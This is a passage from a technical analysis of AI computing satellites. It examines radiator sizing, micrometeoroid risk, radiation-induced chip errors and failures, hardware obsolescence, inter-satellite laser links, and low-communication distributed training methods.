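| Forethought, 40 °C | calculation | about 360 | 0.3 t |
| Bargatin and colleagues | preliminary design | about 400 | 0.3 t |

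The lightest estimates depend on very thin panels. Bargatin and colleagues assume about 0.8 kilograms per square meter, whereas Turyshev gives a range of 2 to 10 once the structure, pipes and puncture protection are included. Forethought's estimate of 2.4 to 3.6 is near the bottom of that range. SpaceX's June figures imply a satellite of around 2 tonnes, so across Turyshev's range a 110-square-meter radiator could make up a tenth to half of its mass.

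The most pessimistic analysis that Forethought found has radiators making up 60% of a satellite's mass. In Forethought's own conservative design they make up 13%, which implies that everything else weighs about 38 kilograms per kilowatt. For radiators to reach 60% of such a satellite, they would have to weigh about 57 kilograms per kilowatt, or 17 to 18 watts per kilogram. The pessimistic case therefore assumes that radiators will do little better than the space station's. That seems too pessimistic, since running warmer would alone more than double the station's performance. But all of the better figures are for radiators that have never flown. How much a heavy radiator adds to the cost also depends on the launch price.

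### Testing the Starmind radiator

Some press reports, such as Monitorul de Galați's, pair the later 250-kilowatt peak with Starmind's June radiator of 110 square meters, which implies a load of about 2.3 kilowatts per square meter. A perfect emitter that absorbed nothing would need to be at 103 °C to shed that much heat continuously. A radiator with ordinary white paint, sunlight on one face and heat from the Earth would need to be at about 121 °C, which is hotter than the chips can run.

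At 60 °C, the same radiator sheds about 115 kilowatts, close to the June version's average load of 120 kilowatts, so that version seems plausible. This holds only if the 110 square meters is the area of one face of the panel and both faces emit. If SpaceX counted both faces in that figure, the panel would be half the size and would have to run at nearly 120 °C even at average load.

All three versions reported in 2026 have about the same average load per square meter. By the heat balance above, their radiators would run at 63 to 65 °C, or about 8 degrees cooler if they are edge-on to the Sun. Both results are close to the upper limit for coolant temperature, which suggests that SpaceX has sized its radiators for chips near their maximum temperature.

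At peak load, the June version would reach about 80 °C and the August one about 90 °C. The satellite could handle short peaks by letting the coolant and metal warm up, then shedding the extra heat later, but long peaks would force the chips to slow down. These temperatures would be somewhat higher if the pumps and power electronics added much heat.

Nvidia's orbital rack will give off about 200 kilowatts of heat, according to the Russian news report *«Кибергалактика» Маска и Хуанга получит солнечные панели размером с три теннисных корта* (2026). To shed that much, the June radiator would have to run at about 100 °C and the August one at about 75 °C. The October radiator, which Naked Science estimated at 230 square meters, would have to run at only about 50 °C, so the rack probably needs a radiator of about that size.

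Existing Starlink satellites offer a weaker check. In *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, van Berkel (2026) calculates that a current Starlink satellite with 40 kilowatts of solar power would need a 19-square-meter two-sided radiator at 97 °C. Including emissivity and absorbed heat, which the calculation ignores, would raise the area to about 23 square meters. Photographs suggest that the real radiators are only a half to a third of the size van Berkel calculates.

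Van Berkel's possible explanations include less efficient solar cells and batteries that store part of the power. If either is right, the satellites shed much less than 40 kilowatts, and we can learn little from their small radiators about how a satellite would cool 120 kilowatts of chips.

### One panel for power, computing and cooling

In the designs so far, the solar array, the chips and the radiator are separate parts connected by wires and pipes. Gaalema and colleagues, at the University of Austin, propose combining all three in a panel 1.7 m square and 6.4 mm thick that runs 1 kilowatt of computing. They would join about 16,600 of these panels into a strip 20 m wide and 2.2 km long. They estimate the strip would supply 16 megawatts, weigh about 150 tonnes and fit in one Starship.

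Solar cells cover the front of each panel, and a thin vacuum gap separates them from the back so that little of their heat gets through. Behind the gap, a chip module about the size of a chocolate bar sits on a vapor chamber, a flat heat pipe that covers the whole panel. Water in the chamber boils next to the chips, and the vapor condenses across the back wall, which is the radiator. The cells radiate most of their waste heat from the front, so only the back is available to cool the chips.

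Because the radiator emits heat from only one face, it has to be as large as the solar array. In the designs with a separate radiator that Gaalema and colleagues compare with theirs, the radiator would be 27% to 41% as large as the array. But their radiator also holds up the solar cells, so the array doesn't need its own structure. The whole panel weighs 3.1 kilograms per square meter, including 2.4 kilograms for the radiator and structure. They give a figure of about 6 kilograms per square meter for the newest solar arrays on the space station, without any chips or radiator.

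Because the heat travels less than a meter, the chips would be only 5 to 7 °C hotter than the radiator. The radiator could run at 35 °C and the chips at about 41 °C, which should save electricity and make the chips last longer.

The design exists only on paper. It depends on custom chips and on thin solar cells that combine silicon with a newer material, perovskite. The designers still need to test how well the perovskite resists radiation in orbit. The strip would unroll from a central hub as tubes along its edges filled with gas. Gaalema and colleagues call its tendency to twist the "highest-priority structural risk", and nobody has flown anything like a flexible sheet more than 2 km long. The startup Sophia Space is developing a similar idea on a smaller scale, with flat tiles that combine solar cells, computing and cooling.

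### Leaks and micrometeoroids

Micrometeoroids, which are grains of natural dust, and small pieces of debris from old spacecraft move fast enough to punch through thin metal. A hole in a radiator tube can drain the coolant and stop every chip on that loop, while one in a solar panel disables a few cells.

Turyshev models punctures as random events whose expected number is the puncture rate multiplied by the radiator's area and its time in orbit. The chance of getting through a mission with no puncture is then

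P₀ = e^(−rate × area × time).

The risk of a hole grows with a radiator's area. Suppose 110 square meters has a 95% chance of lasting five years without a hole, a figure invented for illustration. A 1-megawatt satellite's 965 square meters would then have about a 64% chance, and the 45,000-square-meter strip of combined panels would get about 21 holes on average over the same period.

Large radiators therefore have to keep working with holes in them. Engineers can divide a radiator into sections, with valves that shut off a leaking one, and put shielding over the tubes. Both measures add mass, which is one reason Turyshev's weight estimates range so widely. Starmind's spare pumping loops should limit the damage from a leak. If each of two loops served half the radiator, a leak in one would leave the satellite running at roughly half power.

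Punctures do less damage to the combined panels because each panel has its own sealed chamber, so a hole disables 1 kilowatt out of 16,000. But the back wall of each chamber is only a quarter of a millimeter of aluminum, which may make holes more frequent.

Starlink's record is encouraging, with no confirmed failures from debris in about 27,000 satellite-years of operation, according to Forethought. But if van Berkel is right about the photographs, a Starmind radiator would have more than ten times the area of a current Starlink's. It would also have joints that unfold in orbit and pumps that have to run for years, and either could leak or fail even if no micrometeoroid hit the radiator.

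## Radiation damage and chips that cannot be repaired

Particles of radiation pass through a satellite's walls and reach its chips. In low orbit, most are protons trapped by Earth's magnetic field in a belt that is densest at altitudes of 3,000 to 4,000 km. Cosmic rays (fast atomic nuclei from outside the solar system) and bursts of protons from the Sun add to the dose. Bargatin and colleagues put the total in a dawn-dusk orbit at about 1,000 times the dose on the ground.

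Some of the damage is gradual. Particles knock electrons loose in the chip's insulating layers, and some of the charge stays trapped there. As it builds up, transistors start to switch at the wrong voltage and leak current, and eventually the chip stops working. The total ionizing dose is the radiation energy that a chip absorbs over its life, measured in rad (one rad is a hundredth of a joule per kilogram).

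A single-event effect is a fault caused by one particle. The particle leaves a track of loose charge, and a nearby transistor may collect enough of it to turn a stored 0 into a 1. Rewriting the bit clears the error. Other strikes freeze the chip until it restarts, and the worst cause latch-up, a short circuit that can burn out the chip unless the power is cut quickly. A strike can also produce a wrong result that no check detects, which engineers call silent data corruption.

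AI chips compute with thousands of small arithmetic units that share controllers. *Safe-NEureka* (2026), which presents a design for a satellite AI processor, notes that one fault in a shared part, such as the scheduler, can therefore spread to many units at once.

### Hardened chips and ordinary ones

Chipmakers can harden a chip against radiation by changing its circuits and materials. Van Berkel says Starlink satellites use hardened versions of a microcontroller and a programmable AMD chip, but rules out hardening for affordable AI in orbit. Hardened chips cost more, run slower and are several manufacturing generations behind current chips. Since each new generation of AI chips does much more work per watt, an old design would also need several times the solar panel and radiator area to do the same work.

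The companies therefore plan to fly chips similar to the ones they use on the ground, with shielding around them and error correction to fix errors caused by radiation that gets through. A 10 mm aluminum wall weighs 27 kilograms per square meter and stops slow protons, but not the fastest protons or most cosmic rays. Forethought estimates that a 20 mm shell would cost $200,000 to launch at $500 per kilogram, compared with $9 million for the chips inside. That implies a shell of about 400 kilograms, a tenth of the maximum satellite mass that Starmind's licence reportedly allows.

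Bargatin and colleagues would save some of that mass by surrounding the electronics with an aluminum heat exchanger a few centimeters thick and full of cooling water.

### Google's beam test

The most detailed evidence on a modern AI chip comes from Google. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues took a Trillium TPU, with the AMD host computer that feeds it work, to a cyclotron at the University of California, Davis, and ran them in a beam of 67 MeV protons. (An MeV, a million electronvolts, is a measure of a particle's energy.)

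The beam was 8 cm wide, enough to cover the processor and the stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the same package. The main heatsink would have blocked the protons, so the team fired the beam from below, through the chassis, a smaller heatsink and the circuit board. The protons lost energy on the way and reached the chip with a range of lower energies.

Meanwhile the chip ran three kinds of tests. One kind wrote patterns to the memory and read them back, another stressed the arithmetic units, and the third ran a transformer, the type of model behind today's chatbots. The memory tests logged errors and kept running. The others stopped at the first significant error, which showed the dose at which it occurred.

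The team expects a chip behind 10 mm of aluminum to absorb about 150 rad a year in Google's target orbit, or 750 rad over five years. The memory tests began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad, nearly three times the five-year dose. Everything else kept working up to 15,000 rad, the highest dose tested, and accumulated radiation caused no permanent failure. Bargatin and colleagues cite older NASA tests in which ordinary graphics chips also had no permanent failures at doses up to 6,000 rad, although they needed occasional resets.

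Only one chip in the test received 15,000 rad, and chips of the same design vary, so a fleet of thousands would contain some weaker ones. The beam also contained only protons, so the test can't rule out destructive single-event effects. Cosmic rays include heavier nuclei, which leave much denser tracks of charge and can cause latch-up in chips that protons don't harm.

The test also delivered radiation much faster than a chip would receive it in orbit. Even the weakest beam delivered about 2 rad a minute, roughly 7,000 times the rate in orbit, and the strongest could deliver five years' worth in 45 seconds. A fast test can overstate the damage because some trapped charge leaks away over months, but it can also miss defects that take time to form. Finally, Trillium is not the chip that SpaceX plans to fly. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say that single-event sensitivity used to fall as transistors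 shrank, but that this trend does not hold for the newest manufacturing processes.

### How altitude changes the dose

Forethought says the number of protons trapped in the belt rises about tenfold for every 300 km of height in this range. The table shows how long a chip would take to reach 2,000 rad, the dose at which memory became irregular in Google's tests.

| Orbit | Aluminum shielding | Dose over five years | Time to reach 2,000 rad | Source |
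|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 km | 10 mm | 250 rad | 40 years | Forethought |
| 550 km | 10 mm | 750 rad | 13 years | Forethought, from Google |
| 600 km | 3.5 mm | about 5,000 rad | 2 years | Turyshev |
| 800 km | 10 mm | 5,000 to 10,000 rad | 1 to 2 years | Forethought |
| 1,200 km | a few mm | 12,000 to 20,000 rad | 6 to 10 months | Turyshev |

Forethought assigns Google's figure of 150 rad a year to an altitude of 550 km, but the example cluster in Google's design would fly at 650 km. If Forethought is right about both the altitude and the tenfold rule, a chip at 650 km would absorb about 320 rad a year, or 1,600 over five years. That is still below 2,000 rad, but much closer to it than the 750 rad you get from Google's figure over the same period.

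Turyshev's figure for 600 km is more than four times what the same rule gives behind 10 mm of aluminum, mostly because it assumes a thinner shield. Thinning the shield to save mass would therefore give up most of the safety margin. Above about 800 km, even a thick shield leaves little margin, and some of the proposals use orbits up to 1,000 km. However, the irregularities in Google's test were not outright failures, and the complete AI model kept running well past the dose at which they appeared.

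### Error rates for one chip and for a fleet

Single-event effects are a bigger problem than accumulated dose at Google's altitude. Google's team measured the average dose a chip absorbed between errors. Dividing the yearly dose of 150 rad by that figure gives the expected number of errors a year.

| Event | Rad per event | Events a year, per unit | Average gap across 100,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
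| Silent data corruption in the TPU | 14.4 to 20 | 7.5 to 10.4 | 30 to 42 seconds |
| Uncorrectable HBM error | 44 | 3.4 | 1.5 minutes |
| TPU crash | 5,000 | 0.03 | 3 hours |
| Host crash from the processor | 450 | 0.33 | 16 minutes |
| Host crash from its memory | 400 | 0.38 | 14 minutes |

Silent corruption comes mainly from the processor's logic and its small on-chip memory. At the typical rate of one silent error per 17 rad, a chip would have about nine a year. If all chips behave like Trillium, a fleet of 100,000, about what 1,400 Starmind satellites would carry, would have about 2,400 a day, or one every 36 seconds.

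Forethought estimates that a chip like Nvidia's H100 would have hundreds of flipped memory bits a day in orbit, but only 0.01 to 0.1 uncorrectable errors a year. Google's beam test implies 3.4 a year, at least 30 times as many. Forethought counts cases in which two bits flip in the same small block of data. A particle that hits the memory's shared circuits could corrupt many bits at once, which may explain the gap.

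Forethought also reports that Google found about one uncorrectable error per 10 million inferences. That matches the rate for memory errors, which the hardware detects. Silent corruptions are about two and a half times as common.

Radiation also comes in bursts that a yearly average doesn't show. The proton belt dips closest to Earth over the South Atlantic, so many satellites receive much of their dose in a few minutes on certain orbits. Protons from a solar storm arrive about an hour after the eruption. Forethought says that an extreme storm, expected once in 150 to 500 years, could temporarily overwhelm error correction.

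### What the errors do to inference and training

A chip running one inference per second answers about 32 million requests a year, so nine silent corruptions would affect roughly one request in every 3 to 4 million. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate one in 3 million and think that rate is probably acceptable. Many corruptions would not visibly change the answer, because AI models tolerate small arithmetic errors.

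Longer jobs are more likely to suffer silent corruption. If a job kept all 72 chips of a Starmind satellite busy for an hour, and the chips failed as often as Google's, it would have about a 7% chance of at least one such error. A wrong digit in a long calculation can do more harm than an odd word in a chat.

An error can also persist. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (2026) describes a beam test of a much smaller AI processor that was classifying images. During one fault, the processor gave the same kind of wrong answer for 39 images in a row, naming a category that none of the test images belonged to. It kept running at normal speed, so the fault would not have been apparent from outside.

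All nine faults in that test began under a beam wide enough to hit the memory and other parts of the circuit board, and none began under a narrower beam aimed at the main chip. This suggests that the parts around an AI chip need as much attention as the chip. The Zynq study recommends checking the content of the answers and making sure that a restart also clears the place where the corrupted data is stored.

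Training is harder to protect because the chips share their results. After each step, the system averages the changes that all the chips propose and updates every copy of the model, so one corrupted number can reach the whole cluster. A bit flip in a number's last digits changes almost nothing, whereas one in the exponent can make the number 10³⁸ times too large. Mid-sized errors are the most dangerous because they are large enough to do harm but harder to notice than huge ones.

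Forethought argues that training has some natural protection against errors, since no single satellite holds the whole model and later steps may smooth the errors out. The second reason seems stronger, because the averaging step passes errors between satellites even if no satellite holds the full model.

Forethought reports that a run Meta carried out on the ground with 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips had 419 hardware failures in 54 days, about one every three hours. In Google's target orbit, a cluster of that size with Trillium's error rates would have about 8,000 uncorrectable memory errors over the same period, or one every nine minutes, as well as about 21,000 silent corruptions.

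Each uncorrectable error can stop the run. The usual defence is a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from which the run can restart. Turyshev gives a simple formula for the share of time lost:

share lost ≈ t ÷ τ + R × (r + τ ÷ 2)

Here t is the time to save a checkpoint, τ is the time between checkpoints, R is the error rate and r is the time to restart. On average, an error destroys half an interval of work.

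If each of the 81 satellites in Google's example cluster carried 72 TPUs, the cluster would have an uncorrectable memory error about every 26 minutes. If checkpoints were saved every 5 minutes and took 30 seconds each, and a restart took a minute, the cluster would lose 10% of its time to saving and 13% to recovery. These timings are invented, but they show that errors that are trivial for one chip can waste almost a quarter of a modest cluster's time. Software that restarts only the affected satellite would waste less.

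Checkpoints don't help with silent corruption, because the system doesn't detect the error and so doesn't go back, and the saved copy may already be corrupted. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say the effect on training needs further study. This seems to fit the evidence better than Forethought's expectation that it won't be a problem.

### Safeguards

Error-correcting codes store extra bits with the data. A common version adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits, a 12.5% overhead, which lets the memory repair any single flipped bit and detect any two. Stronger codes can survive the loss of a whole memory chip, but Forethought says they take up tens of percent more space. Memory controllers can also regularly read through all the data and repair single flips before a second one lands in the same block. For inference, the operator can reload the model from a clean copy now and then.

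None of this catches errors in the processor's logic, one of the main sources of silent corruption in Google's test. Running every calculation twice and comparing the results would catch nearly all of these errors but would halve the computing power. *Safe-NEureka* proposes building redundancy into the processor.

Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation in AI models, can be checked with less computation. If C = A × B, the sum of each column of C must equal the matching entry of (the sum of A's rows) × B. For matrices with a thousand rows and columns, this check adds well under 1% to the arithmetic. It has to allow for ordinary rounding errors, so it can miss small corruptions, which do the least harm.

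Orbital software will need ways to recover from interruptions even without radiation. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Infrastructure in Space* that overheating interrupted an AI model running on a satellite, so the system had to save and restore its progress. The same methods would help after a crash caused by radiation.

### Failures that nobody can fix

Chips also wear out and break for ordinary reasons. When one failed in Meta's cluster, a technician could replace it, and training resumed from the last checkpoint. In orbit, no technician can replace a failed chip, so its share of the panels and radiators goes to waste.

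Forethought estimates from Meta's record that about 9% of chips are lost each year. If each of the 419 failures had destroyed a chip, the rate would be 17%, so 9% implies that about half of them did. That seems reasonable, because a fault can stop a training run without destroying a chip, but the estimate is based on one cluster that was running at full load.

| Chips lost per year | Left after five years | Average working over five years | Chips to launch for each one needed at the end |
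|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 93% | 1.2 |
| 9% | 62% | 80% | 1.6 |
| 17% | 39% | 65% | 2.5 |

The loss is smaller than it looks from the 62% figure, because most of the chips work for most of the time. By the end, the solar array would also have fallen to about two thirds of its original power, which is close to what the surviving chips would need. An operator who accepts the shrinking output can therefore leave out most of the extra panels otherwise needed to offset the array's decline. The effect on total cost depends on launch prices.

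Losses affect small groups of chips sooner. At 9% a year, a satellite with 72 chips would lose six or seven in its first year, and the chance of losing none would be about one in a thousand. If software used 64 of them and kept 8 as spares, the spares would run out after about 15 months. After that, the satellite would have to run smaller models or run models more slowly.

Whole satellites fail as well. Forethought says that the parts that control a spacecraft's orientation cause about 20% of failures. In Turyshev's examples, losing 10% or 20% of the satellites each year would reduce a fleet's total output over five years by 21% or 37%, respectively. A flaw in a shared design or a bad software update could disable many satellites at once, and spares of the same design would not prevent this.

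Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call spare chips the simplest answer to chip failures. Operators could also run chips on the ground for a few weeks before launch to weed out those with early defects. Forethought adds that orbit has no dust, humidity or changes in room temperature. But launch shakes every connection, and chips whose cooling runs close to its limit, as Starmind's probably would, tend to age faster. Satellites that pass through Earth's shadow also warm and cool on every orbit, unless batteries keep the chips working.

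Software is much easier to repair than chips. Li and colleagues tested an update system called SateLight on BUPT-2, a Chinese research satellite. SateLight cut the time needed to send updates by 57% on average, installed every one correctly and could return to the old version. Engineers can use such updates to work around a failed part, as long as the satellite still responds.

### What the chips in orbit have shown

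Starcloud-1 carries five Nvidia chips, including an H100. Starcloud's chief executive, Philip Johnston, told Observer that the satellite was doing "better than we could have hoped for", but he gave no count of errors or failures (*Starcloud CEO Philip Johnston on Putting the First A.I. Data Center in Space*, 2026).

Even if none of Starcloud-1's five chips failed, that would be weak evidence of a low failure rate. If chips failed at 9% a year, all five would survive a year 62% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 9% would take about 32 chip-years without a failure, which is more than six years for Starcloud-1. A single Starmind satellite with 72 chips could reach that total in less than six months.

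Starcloud-1 also flies low, at about 320 km according to Observer. By Forethought's tenfold rule, it would receive about a sixth of the radiation it would get at 550 km. Its survival is therefore weak evidence that hardware would survive in the higher orbits most proposals use.

Google's satellite should provide better data on errors, since the team can compare the results with its beam test. In October, soon after the launch, Techno-Science's *Google sent its AI chips into orbit* (2026) reported that Google hadn't published any performance figures.

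Google's planned radiation tests in orbit will produce few errors to count. If one TPU ran for 20 minutes of every orbit, about a fifth of the time, it would have only about two silent corruptions in a year, based on the beam results. A count of zero or five would be consistent with that prediction. The team could learn more by counting flipped bits in memory, which should be far more common.

### Chips that cannot be upgraded

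A satellite loses value as better chips appear, even if its own chips still work. Johnston expects Starcloud's satellites to last five years because he expects their chips to last that long, according to Patria.cz's *Malý krok pro člověka, velký skok pro AI?*, a Czech report based on a CNBC interview. Forethought also assumes five years, and says that the work chips do per watt increases 5 to 10 times every few years.

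On the ground, an operator can replace old chips and keep the building, the cooling and the grid connection. If new chips did five times as much work per watt, the same connection would support five times as much computing. In orbit, the power supply is attached to the old chips, so upgrading means launching a new satellite with new panels and radiators.

Turyshev adds this loss to the loss from failures. If 10% of satellites fail each year, a fleet delivers about 79% of what it would with no failures. If the best chips on the ground also improve by about 20% a year, the fleet delivers only 52% of what an equally powerful fleet would if it never failed and always had the newest chips. Forethought's range implies much faster improvement, since fivefold in four years is about 50% a year.

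The chips lose value before they are used, because the satellite maker has to install and test them and then wait for a launch. If new chips improve by 50% a year, a six-month delay makes the chips lose almost a fifth of their value relative to the newest ones. The owner also cannot resell them after launch. Engadget's *NVIDIA's 'Kyber Galaxy' GPUs are designed for Elon Musk's orbiting AI data centers* (2026) notes that lenders accepted Nvidia chips as security for a $43 billion financing package for SpaceX, and the lenders would struggle to recover any chips that had gone into orbit.

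An AI takeoff could shorten or lengthen a satellite's useful life. If AI systems helped design chips, better ones would arrive sooner, and those in orbit would become outdated faster. But if factories couldn't keep up with demand, companies would want every working chip they had. On the ground, an old chip uses power that a new one could use better, so it eventually makes sense to switch it off. In orbit, nothing else can use that power, so the operator would have little reason to switch off an old chip until it broke.

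## Links, latency and which AI work fits in orbit

A chip in orbit is worth launching only if data reaches it fast enough to keep it busy. Chips in the same satellite exchange data over short wires, lasers connect satellites to each other, and radio or laser links connect satellites to the ground. Each link has an equivalent on Earth. The table gives rates in gigabits per second (Gbps) and short delays in microseconds (µs).

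| Link | Rate in orbit | Delay in orbit | Equivalent on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip to chip, inside a satellite | hundreds of Gbps per chip, or more | about 1 µs | the same, inside a rack |
| Satellite to satellite | up to 100 Gbps per laser today, about 10,000 planned | under 1 µs of travel at 200 m, plus equipment | about 58,000 Gbps per rack, 1 µs per link |
| Satellite to ground | 100 to 200 Gbps at peak, roughly 10 on average | 2 to 7 milliseconds direct, up to about 40 through relays | tens of thousands of Gbps per fiber pair, 5 milliseconds per 1,000 km |

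A satellite that carries a whole rack keeps the rack's internal wiring, so the chips running a job within that rack can exchange data as fast as they would on the ground. Links become a problem when a job needs more than one satellite or has to move a lot of data to or from Earth.

### How lasers could get faster

Today's commercial laser links work over thousands of kilometers, and Starlink's carry about 100 Gbps over distances of up to 5,400 km. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that a laser beam from a telescope 10 cm wide spreads to at least 95 m in radius after 5,000 km. A telescope of the same size at that distance would catch at most 1.6 millionths of a watt from a 5-watt transmitter.

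The received power falls with the square of the distance, so halving the distance gives four times the power. Google's team wants to use the fiber-optic equipment found in ground data centers, which sends 400 Gbps on one wavelength of infrared light. One telescope can send 24 wavelengths at once, for a total of 9,600 Gbps, or roughly 10 terabits per second (Tbps). The receiver then needs about 0.24 milliwatts, 150 times what arrives over 5,000 km. That requires a distance about 12 times shorter (the square root of 150), or around 400 km. The team puts the limit at about 300 km.

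The reason to fly satellites only 100 to 200 m apart is to add parallel beams, since 10 Tbps alone doesn't require it. At 5 km, one beam needs the telescope's full 10 cm opening to stay narrow enough. Beams can use smaller openings at shorter distances, so the same 10 cm can hold four beams at 1.25 km and sixteen at 320 m. In principle, sixteen beams of 9.6 Tbps each would carry about 150 Tbps.

So far, Google's team has sent 800 Gbps each way across a short gap on a laboratory bench, using off-the-shelf parts. That is a twelfth of what one telescope is supposed to carry, and the test did not involve moving satellites. At 5 km, the team wants the beam to wander no more than 5 mm, an accuracy of one millionth of a radian. It says commercial laser terminals already point that well over much longer distances, so pointing one beam is probably not the main difficulty. Pointing several beams from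 each satellite while dozens of satellites move around one another is harder. Forethought describes Google's proposal as reaching perhaps 1 to 2 Tbps per pair of transceivers, which is closer to the bench result than to Google's target of 10 Tbps.

### Holding a cluster together in free fall

Satellites this close together would use a lot of propellant to hold fixed positions, so Agüera y Arcas and colleagues let them fall freely on slightly different orbits that all take the same time to go around the Earth. Seen from the middle of the cluster, each satellite traces a small ellipse, twice as long as it is high, once per orbit. A satellite on the rim starts 1 km ahead of the center, then passes 500 m above it, 1 km behind it and 500 m below it.

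The whole cluster stretches and squeezes twice per orbit, but each satellite keeps the same neighbors. The movement is slow. The usual equations for neighboring orbits give a speed of about 1 meter per second for a satellite on the rim relative to the center, and about 20 cm per second between satellites 200 m apart. The cluster also lies flat in the plane of its orbit, which faces the Sun roughly head-on in a dawn-dusk orbit, so the satellites don't shade one another.

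The pattern would repeat forever if the Earth were a perfect sphere with no air, but the equatorial bulge that keeps a sun-synchronous orbit turning with the Sun also distorts the cluster. The team found that changing the ratio of the ellipses slightly, from 2:1 to 2:1.0037, cuts the remaining drift to less than 3 meters per second a year for each kilometer from the center. Over five years, a satellite on the rim would need a velocity change of 15 meters per second. With an ion thruster that expels gas at 20 km per second, the propellant for that would be less than 0.1% of the satellite's mass.

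Fuel is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle, but the room between satellites may be. A Starmind satellite has a wingspan of 70 m, so two of them with centers 100 m apart could have just 30 m between their wingtips. SpaceX could instead fly them a kilometer apart, which would lose some parallel beams but keep the 10 Tbps.

### Training across 8,000 satellites

Slow links affect training most, because the racks, each working on different text, have to average their gradients (the changes each has computed for the model) after every step. This operation, called all-reduce, takes a lot of time even on the ground. Van Berkel cites estimates that communication took 20% to 50% of the training time for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, depending on the generation of chips.

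He compares a ground data center of 8,000 racks with a constellation of 8,000 satellites that each supply 100 kilowatts, roughly a gigawatt in each case. He measures bisection bandwidth, the amount of data that can cross between two halves of a network each second. On the ground, each rack has 72 links of 100 gigabytes per second, and layers of switches connect every rack to every other, which gives a bisection bandwidth of 28,800 terabytes per second.

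Satellites can only aim lasers at a few neighbors. Van Berkel considers a flat grid with four links per satellite and a cube with six, and in both the edges connect back to the opposite side. With today's 100 Gbps lasers, or 12.5 gigabytes per second, the totals for N satellites are

flat grid: 2 × √N × 12.5 gigabytes per second = 2.25 terabytes per second

cube: 2 × N^(2/3) × 12.5 gigabytes per second = 10 terabytes per second

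The ground network therefore has 2,900 to 13,000 times the capacity, but that is more than it needs, so a fleet isn't that many times slower.

Van Berkel's model with a trillion parameters illustrates the real slowdown. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each token, and he assumes the racks together process a million tokens per step, for a total of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. At half their peak speed, 8,000 racks finish that in 3 milliseconds. He assumes that 12 bytes per parameter, or 12 terabytes, then have to cross the middle of the network. The last column of the table is for a method, discussed below, that exchanges data only once every 128 steps.

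| Network | Bisection bandwidth | Time to move 12 TB | Slowdown against 3 ms of computing | Slowdown with one exchange per 128 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground racks | 28,800 TB/s | 0.4 ms | none | none |
| Flat grid, 100 Gbps | 2.25 TB/s | 5.3 s | about 1,800 times | about 14 times |
| Cube, 100 Gbps | 10 TB/s | 1.2 s | 400 times | about 3 times |
| Flat grid, 10 Tbps | 225 TB/s | 53 ms | 18 times | none |
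| Cube, 10 Tbps | 1,000 TB/s | 12 ms | 4 times | none |

With today's lasers, training in the usual way would be far too slow to be practical. Google's planned links would still make it 4 to 18 times slower than on the ground, a poor use of expensive chips. Van Berkel adds that common all-reduce methods send data across the middle of the grid once for each dimension, which would make the orbital figures two or three times worse.

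Orbital mechanics also make the cube hard to maintain. A satellite placed to one side of the orbital plane crosses that plane twice per orbit. Holding it 1 km to the side with thrusters would take a velocity change of about 36 km per second every year, nearly four times what a rocket needs to reach orbit. The layers of a three-dimensional cluster would therefore have to pass through one another, so the cube is best treated as an upper limit.

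The same problem affects one of van Berkel's suggested fixes, a "Clos" constellation named after the switched networks used on the ground. It would put compute satellites in one plane and switching satellites in a parallel one, but even 200 m apart, the planes could not stay parallel without constant thrust. He also considers putting more computing power in each satellite, but that makes the network worse. With satellites eight times as powerful, the cube would have 10 satellites on a side instead of 20, and a quarter as many links would cross the middle.

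Some of Van Berkel's assumptions make orbit look worse than it should. A million tokens per step across 8,000 racks is only 125 tokens per rack. With 4 million tokens, each step would take 12 milliseconds to compute, and the cube with 10 Tbps links would just about keep up. The flat grid would need about 18 million. Van Berkel argues that the batch can't grow freely because training stops converging well, so it is unclear how far a developer could increase it. He also assumes a delay of 20 µs per link, although light crosses 200 m in less than 1 µs.

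### Training with fewer exchanges

Van Berkel recognizes that a different method could make training in orbit workable, but says "there are no obvious alternatives to all-reduce". That seems too strong. DiLoCo (distributed low-communication) training methods still average results across the network, but hundreds of times less often.

In DiLoCo, each group of chips (a learner) trains its own copy of the model on its own data for a fixed number of steps, H, then calculates how much its parameters have changed since the last exchange. The system averages these changes over all the learners and updates the shared model, treating the average as one large gradient. If H is 128, the learners communicate 1/128 as often as if they exchanged updates after every step. The last column of the table, where even today's lasers come within a factor of 3 to 14 of the ground, assumes this value of H.

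The model gets slightly worse when learners exchange data less often. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) tests this on a small language model with two learners. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 34.1 with constant exchange, 35.4 with one exchange every 128 steps and 36.4 with one every 512. A compressed version of the method scored 35.5 and cut the data sent from 94 gigabytes to 6.7. The study also lists 200,000 gigabytes for constant exchange, which seems inconsistent with the other figures, since exchanging 128 times less often should cut the data by a factor of 128, not 2,000.

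*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes a method in which learners send pieces of the model to a central synchronizer in the background and keep training while they wait. The synchronizer combines the pieces it has received once enough learners have sent theirs, so a crashed or slow learner doesn't hold up the others. The team reports results comparable to ordinary training on text and images.

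Training with independent learners suits orbit, where chips crash more often. In a simulation of 600,000 chips that each fail once a year, ordinary training that can drop failed machines spent 69% of its time on useful work, while training with 16 independent learners spent 96%. In Google's beam test, memory errors alone would interrupt each chip about 3.4 times a year, so 175,000 chips in orbit would have about as many interruptions as the 600,000 in the simulation. However, the study's real training runs used only thousands of chips, and the method does not prevent silent corruption from entering the shared model through averaging.

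The case for orbit weakens when the satellites have to be divided into learners. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes a trade-off in which communicating less makes the learners' changes combine less well, and more learners make it worse. The results in these studies cover 2 to 16 learners, so a run that used each of 8,000 satellites as a learner would be far outside them. With 16 learners of 500 satellites each, the satellites within a learner would still have to exchange gradients at every step. On a flat grid with 100 Gbps lasers and a million tokens per learner, they would run about 450 times too slowly.

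A more promising arrangement is to make each of Google's 81-satellite clusters a learner, which would take about 100 clusters. On the same assumptions, with 10 Tbps links inside the cluster, each step would take about 0.3 seconds to compute and 0.5 seconds to communicate, so doubling the batch would make the two times roughly equal. Each cluster would also have to send the others about 2 terabytes (two bytes per parameter) roughly once a minute, which three of today's 100 Gbps lasers could carry.

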